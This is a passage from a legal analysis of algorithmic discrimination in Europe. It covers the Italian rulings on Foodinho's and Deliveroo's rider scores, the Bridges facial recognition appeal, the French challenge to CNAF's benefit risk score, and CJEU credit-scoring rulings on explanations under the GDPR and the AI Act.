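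Customers' ratings made up 15% of the score Foodinho gave its riders. Only bad ratings counted, and only if the customer gave certain reasons. One of these was that the rider was "unprofessional", while a complaint that the order never arrived did not affect the score. Such a vague reason leaves plenty of room for prejudice, and riders could not offset bad ratings with good ones.

Deliveroo argued that its ranking caused riders only minor inconvenience. Garante Privacy rejected this, because the system gave or denied people opportunities to work. It cited the Bologna court, which had also concluded that shifts ran out as riders with priority booked them. The regulator also rejected Deliveroo's claim that its British parent company was responsible for the app's data processing, since the Italian company used the platform to organise its own deliveries.

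Both companies had breached Article 22 of the GDPR. Like Svea, they could rely on the contract exception, but they had not given riders the safeguards it requires. The authority also criticised them under Article 22 for not checking whether the algorithms' results were correct and for not minimising the risk of discriminatory effects.

The authority did not find discrimination. It did not compare the scores of men and women, or of Italian and foreign riders, and it did not decide whether penalising strikers was discriminatory. Nardocci (2021) nevertheless discusses the two decisions in connection with the constitutional principle of equality. The decisions show that a regulator can act when a check is missing, without first proving the harm the check should have caught.

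The authority gave Foodinho and Deliveroo 60 days to start regular checks of their algorithms' accuracy, partly to comply with the Italian ban on discrimination against riders, and another 90 days to complete them. Both companies also had to prevent discriminatory use of customer ratings, and to check this again whenever they changed how ratings affected the score. Euronews (2021) reported that the authority had ordered Foodinho to change its algorithms, but the order was somewhat less direct.

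### Foodinho's second fine

On 1 October 2022 a Foodinho rider, Sebastian Galassi, died in a road accident in Florence while making a delivery. The company then sent a message to his account saying that the account had been deactivated. After press reports about this, the authority opened a new investigation. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), Foodinho said that an employee had deactivated the account to stop others from using it, and that the system had sent the standard message by mistake.

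The inspectors also obtained the new formula for the score. The weights now varied by city, and those for Florence differed considerably from the ones Foodinho had reported in 2019:

| Part of the score | 2019 | Florence, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 10% | 45% |
| Customers' ratings | 15% | 33% |
| Work at times of high demand | 35% | 17% |
| Ratings by shops and restaurants | 5% | Not included |
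| Productivity, including accepting orders quickly and checking in for booked shifts | 35% | Not included |
| Booked shifts the rider missed | Part of productivity | 5% |

Riders could now cancel without a penalty until one minute before a shift, and missing a shift directly affected only 5% of the score. But the score covered the last 28 days of use, and a rider who worked fewer shifts in that period would deliver fewer orders. Someone who fell ill or went on strike could still lose points this way, mainly through the part of the score that had grown to 45%. An audit of only the penalty for missed shifts would not detect this.

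The company also stretched the scores to fit a scale from 0 to 5, which could turn small differences between riders into large ones. If the lowest score in a city was 4 and the highest was 5, a rider with 4.2 ended up with 1.

QuotidianoPiù (2024) reports that the authority fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders, whom the company had tracked even after working hours. The authority also banned further use of the facial recognition data that Foodinho had used to verify riders' identities. The fine was almost twice the first one, which suggests that the 2021 decision had not made the company comply with the law.

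### What each route revealed and changed

As in Finland, the equality claim succeeded without evidence from the data protection authority. The authority had inspected Deliveroo's systems before the unions sued, but published its decision seven months after the court ruled. To win, the unions relied on the published rules of the score, witnesses and a favourable burden of proof.

That was possible because the disadvantage was visible in the rules. The unions would have had a much harder time showing, for example, that customers gave foreign riders worse ratings, because they would have needed access to the ratings. The authority's inspection powers would have mattered more in such a case.

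The authority also examined an algorithm called "Frank", which according to Garante Privacy assigned orders to riders during their shifts and was separate from the booking system. Marco Biagi Foundation's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna*, like other commentators, uses the name for the algorithm in the court case. The authority found no sign that Deliveroo had stopped using Frank, and ordered the company to explain to riders how it assigned orders.

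It is hard to say whether the unions' lawsuit, the authority's investigation or a new collective agreement for delivery riders made Deliveroo give up the ranking. By November 2020 the lawsuit was pending, and the authority had notified the company of suspected breaches nine months earlier. The collective agreement took effect on 3 November, the day after the old system ended.

The fines were about fifty times the damages, although the companies could settle by paying half. None of that money went to the riders. A rider who had lost shifts would still have had to bring an individual claim and prove how much work they had lost because of the score.

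### The Platform Work Directive

In October 2024 the EU adopted a directive on platform work, which covers delivery riders, drivers and others who find work through apps. Its rules on algorithms draw on both anti-discrimination law and data protection law, and they apply whether or not these people are employees.

Most of them build on the GDPR. Platforms must tell workers and their representatives which automated systems they use and what those systems take into account. Platforms may not collect personal data while a person is neither working nor offering to work, or use data to predict whether someone will join a union or take collective action. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Workers can also demand an explanation and a review of important decisions that a system only supported, a right that goes beyond Article 22 of the GDPR. Data protection authorities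 enforce these rules and can impose fines as high as those under the GDPR.

Equality law's influence is clearest in the duty to evaluate. At least every two years, platforms must examine how their systems' decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment, and must involve workers' representatives. If they find a high risk of discrimination, they must act, if necessary by changing or abandoning the system. Courts can order platforms to disclose evidence, and workers' representatives can take part in proceedings. Italy allows claims without a victim, but the directive does not require other states to do so. It also leaves the list of protected grounds unchanged, so it does not settle whether penalising strikers counts as discrimination.

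Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In a state that has missed the deadline, riders generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private platform and still have to rely on the GDPR and existing national law.

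## Welsh facial recognition and French benefit scoring: both laws in one court

In Italy, a court applied equality law to a delivery platform, and a regulator applied data protection law in separate proceedings. A claimant can also ask one court to apply both laws. Edward Bridges, of Cardiff, did so in his case against South Wales Police over its facial recognition system. In 2024, fifteen French organisations did the same in a case against CNAF, the national family benefits fund, over the score it uses to choose whom to check. Bridges won without showing that the software was biased, because British equality law required the police to investigate possible bias themselves. The French organisations do not rely on such a duty, so they have to argue about the score's effects and CNAF's reasons for using it.

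### How the police matched faces

In a pilot project, South Wales Police set up cameras in busy public places and ran the live video through AFR Locate, a program that picked out each face and compared it with a watchlist of people the police wanted to find. According to barnoldlaw's *Biometrics and automated facial recognition* (2020), a blog post that reproduces the court's media summary, the program automatically deleted the image if it found no match. If it found one, it alerted the person in charge, usually a police officer, who compared the pictures and decided whether to act.

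Such a program measures how similar two faces are and raises an alert when the similarity exceeds a chosen threshold. With a lower threshold, it finds more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones. If the program is worse at telling women or Black people apart, perhaps because its developer trained it on too few of their faces, the same threshold will produce more false alerts for them.

South Wales Police used facial recognition about 70 times and scanned the claimant, Bridges, twice, once at a protest, according to *Bridges v South Wales Police*, a presentation by Goulding (2021), a lawyer at the civil liberties organisation Liberty. A lower court dismissed the claim in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges on three of five grounds. One concerned the right to private life, one data protection law and one equality law.

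### The impact assessment

The police had carried out a data protection impact assessment. The Data Protection Act 2018, which put the EU's directive on police data into UK law, required them to describe the processing, assess the risks to people's rights and set out measures against those risks.

Their assessment discussed privacy but assumed that the project respected the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court concluded that the project did not, because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The assessment had therefore misjudged the risks and proposed no measures to deal with this problem, so it did not meet the act's requirements.

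This finding would have been the same even if the program had worked equally well for everyone. Strict rules on watchlists and locations would have fixed both problems, but the police still would not have known whether the program misidentified women more often than men. Bridges raised that question under equality law.

### The duty to find out about bias

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires British public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. It grew out of an earlier duty on race that followed the inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager killed in London in 1993. A passage quoted in the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* describes the introduction of the race duty as a move away from a fault-based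 system, in which only those who had committed an unlawful act were liable. Authorities now had to consider changing their practices without waiting for a victim to prove an unlawful act.

The Court of Appeal also listed the principles from earlier cases. An authority must consider equality seriously and with an open mind, and must keep doing so after a policy starts. It can't delegate the duty. If it lacks relevant information, it must obtain it, which often means consulting the groups concerned. If it has done all this, it may decide for itself how much weight to give equality against other aims.

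The lower court had found "an air of unreality" in Bridges's argument. The Court of Appeal disagreed and said the argument raised "a serious issue of public concern". The court had expert evidence that facial recognition programs can be biased, but the expert could not assess this one because the manufacturer kept the details confidential. The police had not tested the program for racial or sex bias or had anyone independent test it. The court understood the manufacturer's commercial reasons for confidentiality but said those reasons did not release the police from their own duty.

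The police also relied on an employee's analysis of past alerts. The court found this insufficient because the police did not know the sex or ethnic origin of everyone the cameras had scanned. Suppose the cameras scan 20,000 white people and 1,000 Black people, and the program raises 40 false alerts for the white group and 8 for the Black group. The program has then wrongly flagged 0.2% of the white people and 0.8% of the Black people, a rate four times as high. An analysis of the alerts alone would show only that five out of six false alerts concerned white people.

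The police could not calculate such rates because the program deleted unmatched faces, which was a privacy safeguard. They could have kept the safeguard and tested the program separately on photographs of people whose sex and ethnic origin they knew.

Having an officer check every alert did not help the police either. The court pointed out that people also make mistakes when identifying faces, and that checking individual alerts did not show whether the police had investigated the program. The Law Gazette reports that the police had breached the duty before and during the deployments of 21 December 2017 and 27 March 2018, and continued to do so.

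### A duty to investigate and a ban on discrimination

The court did not decide whether AFR Locate was biased, and it noted that there was no clear evidence of bias. In *PSED*, a barrister's note on the case, Goudie (2020) stresses the court's statement that the duty concerns process and not outcome. Process mattered to the court because authorities make better decisions when they are better informed, and because a proper process makes them accountable to the public whatever they decide.

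An authority can therefore break the duty without harming anyone. Even if later tests had shown that the program was equally accurate for every group, the police would still have acted unlawfully by using it without checking. Conversely, a police force might test a program, find that it raises more false alerts for women, consider this carefully and use the program anyway. The force might have met the equality duty, but a woman wrongly stopped could still claim indirect discrimination.

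The tests would also give that woman the kind of evidence the refused applicant lacked in the earlier lender example. A public authority under the equality duty cannot simply choose not to collect such figures, although the duty does not guarantee that a victim will see them. *Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) treats the case as a dispute over whether the government or the person affected should have to test an algorithm, and welcomes the court's guidance. It seems right that the police should have to test the program, since they, unlike Bridges, chose it and could have refused to buy it from a company that would not let them test it.

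The duty has modest practical force, however, because a court enforcing it normally requires an authority to consider the matter properly, not to reach a particular result. The Court of Appeal's *Order* (2020) shows that the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection authority, took part in the appeal with its own barristers. Britain's equality body did not intervene, although the finding on bias was based on equality law.

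### What the French score predicts

CNAF's local offices pay family, housing and low-income benefits. A computer program uses personal data to give each household a risk score every month, and inspectors choose whom to check from lists of the highest scores. The program covers more than 32 million people, according to *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), a statement by the Syndicat des avocats de France, a lawyers' union that is one of the claimants. In 2021 CNAF carried out 254,158 checks because of high scores, equal to about 1.9% of the 13.66 million households it then paid.

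The score estimates the risk that CNAF has paid a household the wrong amount. CNAF tested the targeting on overpayments of at least €600 over six months, according to the minutes of its ethics committee (CNAF, 2025). An overpayment isn't necessarily due to fraud, since a parent who works irregular hours can easily report the wrong income by mistake. But Vincent Dubois, a sociologist CNAF had commissioned to study its checks, found that inspectors tended to presume fraud when a score was high.

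In January 2026 CNAF introduced a new version and published its source code. It has two parts, because since March 2025 recipients' income declarations have come with some figures already filled in. One part scores the months before that change and the other the months after it, and CNAF combines them in proportion to the number of months. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2026), in *Mémoire en observations*, a brief by the claimants' lawyer, lists the weights, including these:

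| Household characteristic | Odds ratio, months without pre-filled income | Odds ratio, months with pre-filled income |
|---|---|---|
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Total benefits of €200 to €1,400 a month | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Total benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Child maintenance may be due, whether or not the household declares any | 1.9 | Not listed |
| Child over 19 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
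| Partner not working | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Two or more changes in minimum-income entitlement in two years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Income of twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

These odds ratios are part of the formula, whereas those in the Dutch childcare case compared outcomes. Suppose a household with none of these characteristics has a 2% risk, or odds of about 0.02. If a separated mother on a low wage gets €300 a month in in-work benefit and might be owed maintenance, then in months without pre-filled income the formula multiplies those odds by 2.7, 1.5 and 1.9, or about 7.7 in total. This raises her risk to nearly 14%. A household on twice the minimum wage with no other listed characteristic has a 1% risk.

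The formula can have this effect without a variable for sex, because most single parents are women, and maintenance and low wages are common among them.

### Who gets the high scores

CNAF's statistics department compared the households with the highest 5% of scores with all recipients in 2024. It examined both the version introduced in 2018 and the new one. According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, the same groups were over-represented in both:

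- single parents, especially single women, and other households with children
- households with an unemployed adult or an income below the minimum wage
- households that receive several benefits or more than €600 a month
- couples with at least one foreign partner, and households with an adult from outside the EU

CNAF told the court that its own study was not reliable or significant enough to prove discrimination. The claimants replied that the study covered every recipient, which rules out sampling error, and that the top 5% should include almost everyone whom inspectors check because of a score. The second point is an inference, and the most heavily checked households might differ from the rest of the 5%. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh answered this objection better in the claimants' earlier reply, *Mémoire en réplique*, by pointing out that for the 2018 version the study also recorded whom CNAF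 actually checked, and that for most groups the shares were similar to those in the top 5%.

### The equality arguments

Under equality law, the claimants mainly argue indirect discrimination. French law helps them because it covers grounds such as economic vulnerability and family situation, which the EU directives do not list. The claimants also invoke the Racial Equality Directive and the 1979 directive on sex equality in state social security.

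Two exclusions weaken the EU arguments. The Racial Equality Directive does not cover discrimination based on nationality, and the 1979 directive excludes most family benefits, which are a large part of what CNAF pays. Single mothers may therefore find it harder to show that EU law covers checks on their benefits, even if they have a good claim under French law.

CNAF argued that the burden of proof could not shift to it because no identified victim had sued. The claimants cited *Feryn*, in which the Court of Justice had shifted the burden without an identified victim. Because the 1979 directive does not mention this shift, they also argued that it is a general principle of EU law.

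CNAF acknowledged that its targeting "by construction" tends to affect low-income households more than better-off ones, though it targets households with no income less. It added that random checks, or checks on the largest payments, would put different pressure on some groups. The first point partly answers the charge of discrimination against the poor, because errors are more likely when a benefit changes with a fluctuating income. But it explains why the groups differ without showing that checking low-income households so much more often is necessary.

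The Defender of Rights, France's equality body, reached much the same view in its observations to the court in October 2025. It accepted that protecting public money and fighting fraud are legitimate aims, but found that CNAF had not given enough information to show that the extra checks on protected groups were appropriate and necessary. CNAF had therefore "not demonstrated the absence of indirect discrimination". *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a statement by La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group leading the claimants, presents this as confirmation of serious discrimination. The quoted conclusion is narrower because it depends on CNAF having the burden of proving that the checks were justified, which CNAF could still try to do.

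The claimants also allege direct discrimination. CNAF says it needs variables such as the number of children to calculate benefits. The claimants reply that using a child's age to calculate a payment harms nobody, but using it to raise a risk score does. This distinction is fair, so CNAF cannot justify using a variable just because it already holds the data. But the claimants go further and argue that using any protected characteristic with an odds ratio above 1 is direct discrimination. They count receiving almost any means-tested benefit as economic vulnerability, so a court that agreed would leave CNAF with very few variables. CNAF says it excluded the most sensitive variables from the new version.

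### The data protection arguments

In their application to the court, which Amnesty International (2024) published in English, the claimants also argue that the processing of personal data is disproportionate, unnecessary and without a legal basis. CNAF has to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR, and the claimants say its own figures show that the score works less well than other ways of choosing whom to check.

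The French claimants also argue that the score is a solely automated decision under Article 22. The Dutch data protection authority had rejected this for the childcare model because an employee reviewed each selected application. The claimants argue that the decision happens earlier, when the computer calculates the score, and rely on a 2023 Court of Justice judgment about credit scores.

CNAF replied that inspectors remain free to decide. Even among households with scores between 0.9 and 1, 37% had not faced a check within 12 months. The claimants read the same table differently, because the share of households checked rose with the score:

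| Score | Households checked within 12 months |
|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 28% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 54% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 63% |

These figures show a strong but not automatic influence, and the share rises only slowly above 0.7. The claimants object that the table combines different kinds of checks and local offices with different cut-off points. Their better evidence is the November 2025 minutes of a CNAF ethics working group, which record that inspectors check nearly all the files in the top 1% because their lists start with the highest scores. The minutes also record a warning of a "real risk" that a court would treat the score as an automated decision.

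A check must also affect people significantly. CNAF said a check merely requires them to answer questions. The Defender of Rights disagreed, calling checks intrusive and potentially stigmatising. Inspectors can visit a recipient's home, question neighbours and count toothbrushes to see whether the recipient lives alone.

The claimants add that if the score hardly affects whom inspectors check, CNAF does not need to process the data of millions of people to calculate it.

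### Where the French case stands

In January 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, had not yet ruled. The Syndicat des avocats de France said that the written phase was ending and that a hearing was likely in the spring. Ten more organisations had joined the original fifteen. EDRi's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) explains that the coalition wanted the court to refer questions to the Court of Justice. CNAF said it was still using the new version in April 2026, and described it as a tool to correct errors and find unpaid entitlements as well as overpayments.

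The change of version complicates the case. The claimants are challenging CNAF's September 2024 refusal to stop using the score, which was then in its 2018 version. They asked for that version's formula only on 28 January 2026, and two days later they still did not know its variables. They have therefore asked the court, as a fallback, to end the use of the score from January 2026 because of the new version. Without that request, CNAF might have lost the case over the old formula and kept using the new one.

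Both kinds of authority appear in the court file. The Defender of Rights submitted its view on discrimination. The French data protection authority, CNIL, is also listed. It had authorised CNAF's targeting in March 2010, but that did not settle whether later versions of the system treated single mothers fairly.

### Could one document satisfy both laws?

The two preventive duties overlap, but they start from different questions:

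| | Data protection impact assessment under the GDPR | British public sector equality duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Public and private organisations planning high-risk uses of personal data | Public authorities, and others when they carry out public functions |
| What they must consider | Whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, the risks to people's rights, and measures against those risks | How to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations |
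| When | Before processing starts, with a review if the risks change | Before a decision and for as long as the policy continues |
| Form | A written assessment with minimum contents | No fixed form |
| Outside involvement | The organisation must consult the data protection authority if a high risk remains | Often consultation with affected groups |

The impact assessment requirement covers private companies, so it would apply to the lender, while the equality duty generally would not. But an organisation can list discrimination as one risk among many and devote most of the assessment to security and retention periods. The equality duty requires public bodies to consider the effect on groups in its own right. It also applies to policies that use no personal data, such as a decision to place cameras mainly in districts where many minority residents live.

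A single document could satisfy both laws, because the equality duty does not prescribe a format. Garden Court Chambers' *The Public Sector Equality Duty* (2021), a set of training slides by barristers, says a record of the steps taken is important evidence and that the authority must assess the risks beforehand, not as a "rearguard action". For AFR Locate, the document would need the rules on watchlists, locations and deletion that the impact assessment should have contained, and false-alert rates by sex and ethnic origin at the threshold the police planned to use. Senior officers would have to read the results before the first deployment and explain why they thought any gap between groups was acceptable.

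For CNAF, a useful document would compare the score with versions that leave out maintenance or in-work benefit and report both the overpayments found and the share of single mothers checked. It should also include a random sample of households, since otherwise CNAF learns mostly about the people it already suspects. (The AI Act requires a separate fundamental rights impact assessment for some systems.)

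An organisation may write the document and still not act on it. CNAF's department completed its study in October 2025, three months before the new version started, and found the over-representation of single mothers that the claimants now challenge.

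## Credit scores before the EU's top court: explanations as evidence

The French organisations can argue about individual variables because CNAF published its formula. People rejected by a bank or an employer seldom have such information. To shift the burden of proof, they must show facts that suggest discrimination, but the organisation that rejected them holds most of the facts. Equality law gives them little help in obtaining those facts. They can get more help from data protection law, especially since the Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in two credit-scoring cases in 2023 and 2025. Neither case was about discrimination, but the explanations the claimants sought could also help someone who suspects it.

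### An applicant with nobody to compare herself with

Galina Meister, a Russian national, had a degree in systems engineering that Germany recognised. In October 2006 she applied for a job as an experienced software developer at the company Speech Design. According to Thompsons, a British law firm that works for trade unions, the company rejected her by letter a few days later without an interview. It soon advertised a similar job and rejected her again.

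Meister suspected that her sex, age or ethnic origin had counted against her. To show this, she needed to compare herself with someone else, ideally the person who got the job, but she did not know whether the company had hired anyone. She asked the German courts to order the company to produce the successful candidate's file.

In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the CJEU held that EU law did not entitle Meister to find out even whether the company had hired someone else. However, a national court may treat a refusal to grant any access to information as one factor suggesting discrimination. The German court could also consider that Speech Design did not dispute Meister's qualifications and had never invited her to an interview.

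The ruling mainly helps claimants who already have some other evidence. An employer might stay silent simply to protect the successful candidate's privacy, and one that discloses a little may avoid an inference of discrimination. The file Meister wanted would also be less useful against an algorithm, since one successful application does not show how much weight a model gave each feature.

### When a score counts as a decision

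In consumer credit, the GDPR right to information about the logic of an automated decision used to be hard to exercise, because one company often calculates the score and another refuses the loan. The scoring company could reply that it had made no decision, and the bank could reply that it did not know how the score was calculated.

A bank refused a loan to a German applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit information agency. SCHUFA told OQ the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret and said that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to disclose more, so OQ sued the authority.

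In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, stresses that this conclusion rested on the German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases".

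The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which generally does not have the formula. After *SCHUFA*, the applicant can demand an explanation from the agency, which has the formula.

The Court set no percentage for "strongly". A score is clearly a decision if the bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score, but this is much less certain if it refuses 60. The French claimants have the same difficulty with CNAF's score. An applicant normally does not know the percentage and may need a data protection authority to find it.

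### A refused phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment.

The agency went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it gave her indicated very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. The Austrian ruling was final. Vienna's city council was responsible for enforcing it but decided that the agency had already given her enough information, so CK sued again.

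The second Austrian court appointed an expert, who drew up a list of what CK would need:

- the data about her that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value, for example age bands
- a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer

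In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that the GDPR gives people a real right to an explanation of how the automated process works and of the result it produced for them. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" concisely and in terms that are easy to understand. It cannot refuse because the process is complicated.

A bare formula does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed account of every step. The right exists so that people can give their view on an automated decision and contest it under Article 22, which they can't do if they don't understand what they received. The Court suggested that it might be enough, for example, to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. CK might learn, say, that the operator would have accepted her at a different address. The agency also had to explain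 why the good score it had reported to her differed from the assessment that led to the refusal.

The Court ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally excluded access to trade secrets was therefore incompatible with the GDPR, because a state cannot decide the result of this weighing in advance. Unlike Speech Design in Meister's case, a credit agency can't decide for itself what an applicant who is entitled to an explanation will learn.

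The Court answered more than five years after the first Austrian judgment, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. In that time the phone contract would have cost CK about €640. Few people would spend so long challenging the refusal of such a small contract, so the ruling will help most if companies and authorities follow it without another lawsuit.

### From an explanation to a comparison

The expert gave sex as one example of the data behind CK's score. EU law prohibits sex discrimination in services, including phone contracts. Suppose a woman in CK's position asks what would have happened if the agency had recorded her as a man, and learns that the operator would have accepted her. She then has the comparison that Meister lacked. The equality directives allow a comparison with how another person "would be treated", so she does not need to find a real man with the same data. The Finnish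 tribunal used the same kind of comparison against Svea.

If the explanation shows that a solely automated decision used ethnic origin, health or other special category data, it may also reveal a breach of the GDPR. Article 22 allows such use only with suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a basis in a law that serves a substantial public interest.

A proxy takes more work. Suppose the earlier lender, whose model uses postcodes, automatically refuses everyone with a score below 560. An applicant of a minority ethnic origin has 540 points and receives this explanation:

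| Change to the applicant's data | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 540 | Refused |
| €300 more income a month | 551 | Refused |
| No existing debts | 556 | Refused |
| A postcode across the river | 572 | Accepted |

The applicant now knows which neutral practice to challenge. Their postcode lowered their score by 32 points, and that alone was enough to lose them the loan. The next step is to find out whom the practice affects. The lender could run the same application through the model with each of the city's ten postcodes. Suppose two of them lower the score by 32 points and the others don't lower it at all. Suppose also that, according to census figures, 60% of the city's minority residents live in those two areas, compared with 15% of everyone else.

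The penalty therefore affects minority residents four times as often. Everyone in the penalised postcodes who would have scored between 560 and 591 without it is refused because of where they live. The applicant can argue that the rule puts the minority at a particular disadvantage, much as the Italian unions relied on the rules of Deliveroo's ranking. If the judge agrees, the lender has to justify its use of postcodes.

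The Court did not say that one applicant can demand a result for every postcode. A lender could argue that a single relevant example is enough to make its decision understandable. An authority investigating a complaint could ask for all ten results, because the GDPR gives it access to all the information it needs for its work.

*Meister* may also help if the lender gives no explanation. The equality directives did not require Speech Design to answer, but the GDPR does require an answer from a lender that makes solely automated decisions. It seems reasonable for a judge to draw a stronger inference from an unlawful refusal than from a lawful one. But a company that ignores every access request treats everyone the same, so its silence should still be only one factor among several.

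### What an explanation leaves out

The postcode test covers residents and points, but it does not show how many people in each group applied or how many the lender refused. Another feature might offset the postcode penalty. For example, the model might give extra points for long employment, and the minority applicants might have been employed longer. Refusal rates would show whether the penalty is offset, but an explanation of one person's result does not include them.

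Changing one feature at a time can also hide a problem. Suppose the same applicant had lost 12 points for their postcode and 12 for living in a large block of flats, and that most of the minority live in such blocks in those areas. Changing either the postcode or the housing alone would raise the score to 552, so the lender could truthfully report that neither change would have altered the result. Changing both would raise the score to 564, and the applicant would get the loan.

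The company also chooses which changes to report, unless the applicant or an authority asks for particular ones. Income and debts are natural choices, since applicants can change them. A test on sex or place of residence is more useful as evidence of discrimination, but the company has little reason to volunteer it. The company may also give a wrong answer. CK's case raised this concern, and the Austrian expert wanted a list of other people's scores to address it.

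An explanation that suits the applicant may be less useful to their lawyer. A statistician could do more with the formula, the intervals and a year of scores than with a clear paragraph about income. The Court did not forbid companies from also providing a formula, but it did not require them to disclose the full algorithm in every case.

Equality bodies could partly make up for this by collecting explanations from many applicants. If 50 people from the two penalised areas each learn that another postcode would have got them the loan, the pattern is hard to dismiss. But people who ask for explanations are not a random sample, and nearly all of them have been refused, so the explanations would still not show how the lender treats other applicants.

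Finally, the right confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has the same weakness as Article 22. If a bank employee weighs the score together with other evidence and sometimes departs from it, the applicant can still ask for their data, but the company may not have to explain the logic. This limit is awkward because an employee with real influence over a decision can still follow a biased score most of the time.

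### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of these decisions. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system to take a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a human takes the decision.

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
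|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions, including scores on which others draw strongly | Decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system, whether or not a human takes them |
| Software covered | Any automated processing of personal data | AI systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits |
| Who must explain | The controller, which may be the credit agency | The organisation that uses the system, such as the bank |
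| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and the result | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |

The AI Act is clearly more helpful for the bank employee's decision. The applicant could learn that the bank had used a score, how it fitted into the procedure and what else the employee considered. But Article 86 puts the duty to explain on the bank, which may know little about the formula, so the applicant might receive a good account of the procedure but a poor one of the score. *SCHUFA* closed this gap for automated decisions.

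The software also has to be an AI system. Svea's points system discriminated, but it might be too simple to qualify. The GDPR covers it whether or not it counts as AI.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR usually takes precedence for fully automated refusals. Neither law entitles an individual to refusal rates by sex or ethnic origin, so an applicant still has to get them through an authority, a court order or the organisation's own tests.

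### The Commission's proposals of November 2025

The European Commission proposed changes to both the right of access and Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus, the package that also amends the AI Act. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an attempt to reduce businesses' compliance costs, with promised savings of €5 billion by 2029.

The GDPR already lets organisations refuse or charge for access requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The Commission wanted to add requests by people who abuse the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". It also wanted to make it easier for organisations to prove that a request is excessive, and to treat very broad requests as excessive.

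For discrimination claims, the most worrying part of the Commission's wording is its reference to other purposes. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled for a patient who wanted their dental records to prepare a claim against the dentist. The patient did not have to give a reason, and it did not matter that the purpose had little to do with data protection. Under the Commission's wording, a lender could argue that an applicant who uses the right of access to prepare a discrimination claim is misusing it.

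The applicant would have a good answer, because the right of access exists partly so that people can check whether an organisation processes their data lawfully, and the GDPR requires processing to be fair. If discriminatory processing is unfair, as the Dutch data protection authority concluded in the childcare affair, then looking for discrimination is a data protection purpose. But the applicant might have to win that argument before seeing any data, and a lender could use the dispute to delay disclosure for months.

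The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to state that solely automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The conditions would remain much the same, but the new wording could matter in doubtful cases, since courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. The Commission also wanted to clarify when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. Under its proposal, a lender could rely on this exception even if an employee could have made the decision.

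### Objections and replies

EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, argued in February that the limits on access would weaken a central tool for uncovering discrimination and other unlawful processing. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected to allowing access only for data protection purposes. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that a study for the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Turki also points to Uber drivers who had used access requests to defend their rights at work.

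In a longer paper, EDRi (2026) warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human review reduced to a formality. People who want a human to reconsider their case have reason to fear this. The effect on evidence is less clear, because if a lender fully automates its refusals, more applicants become entitled to an explanation under the GDPR. The explanation helps them only if the right of access remains strong, so the two proposals together are more harmful than the change to Article 22 alone.

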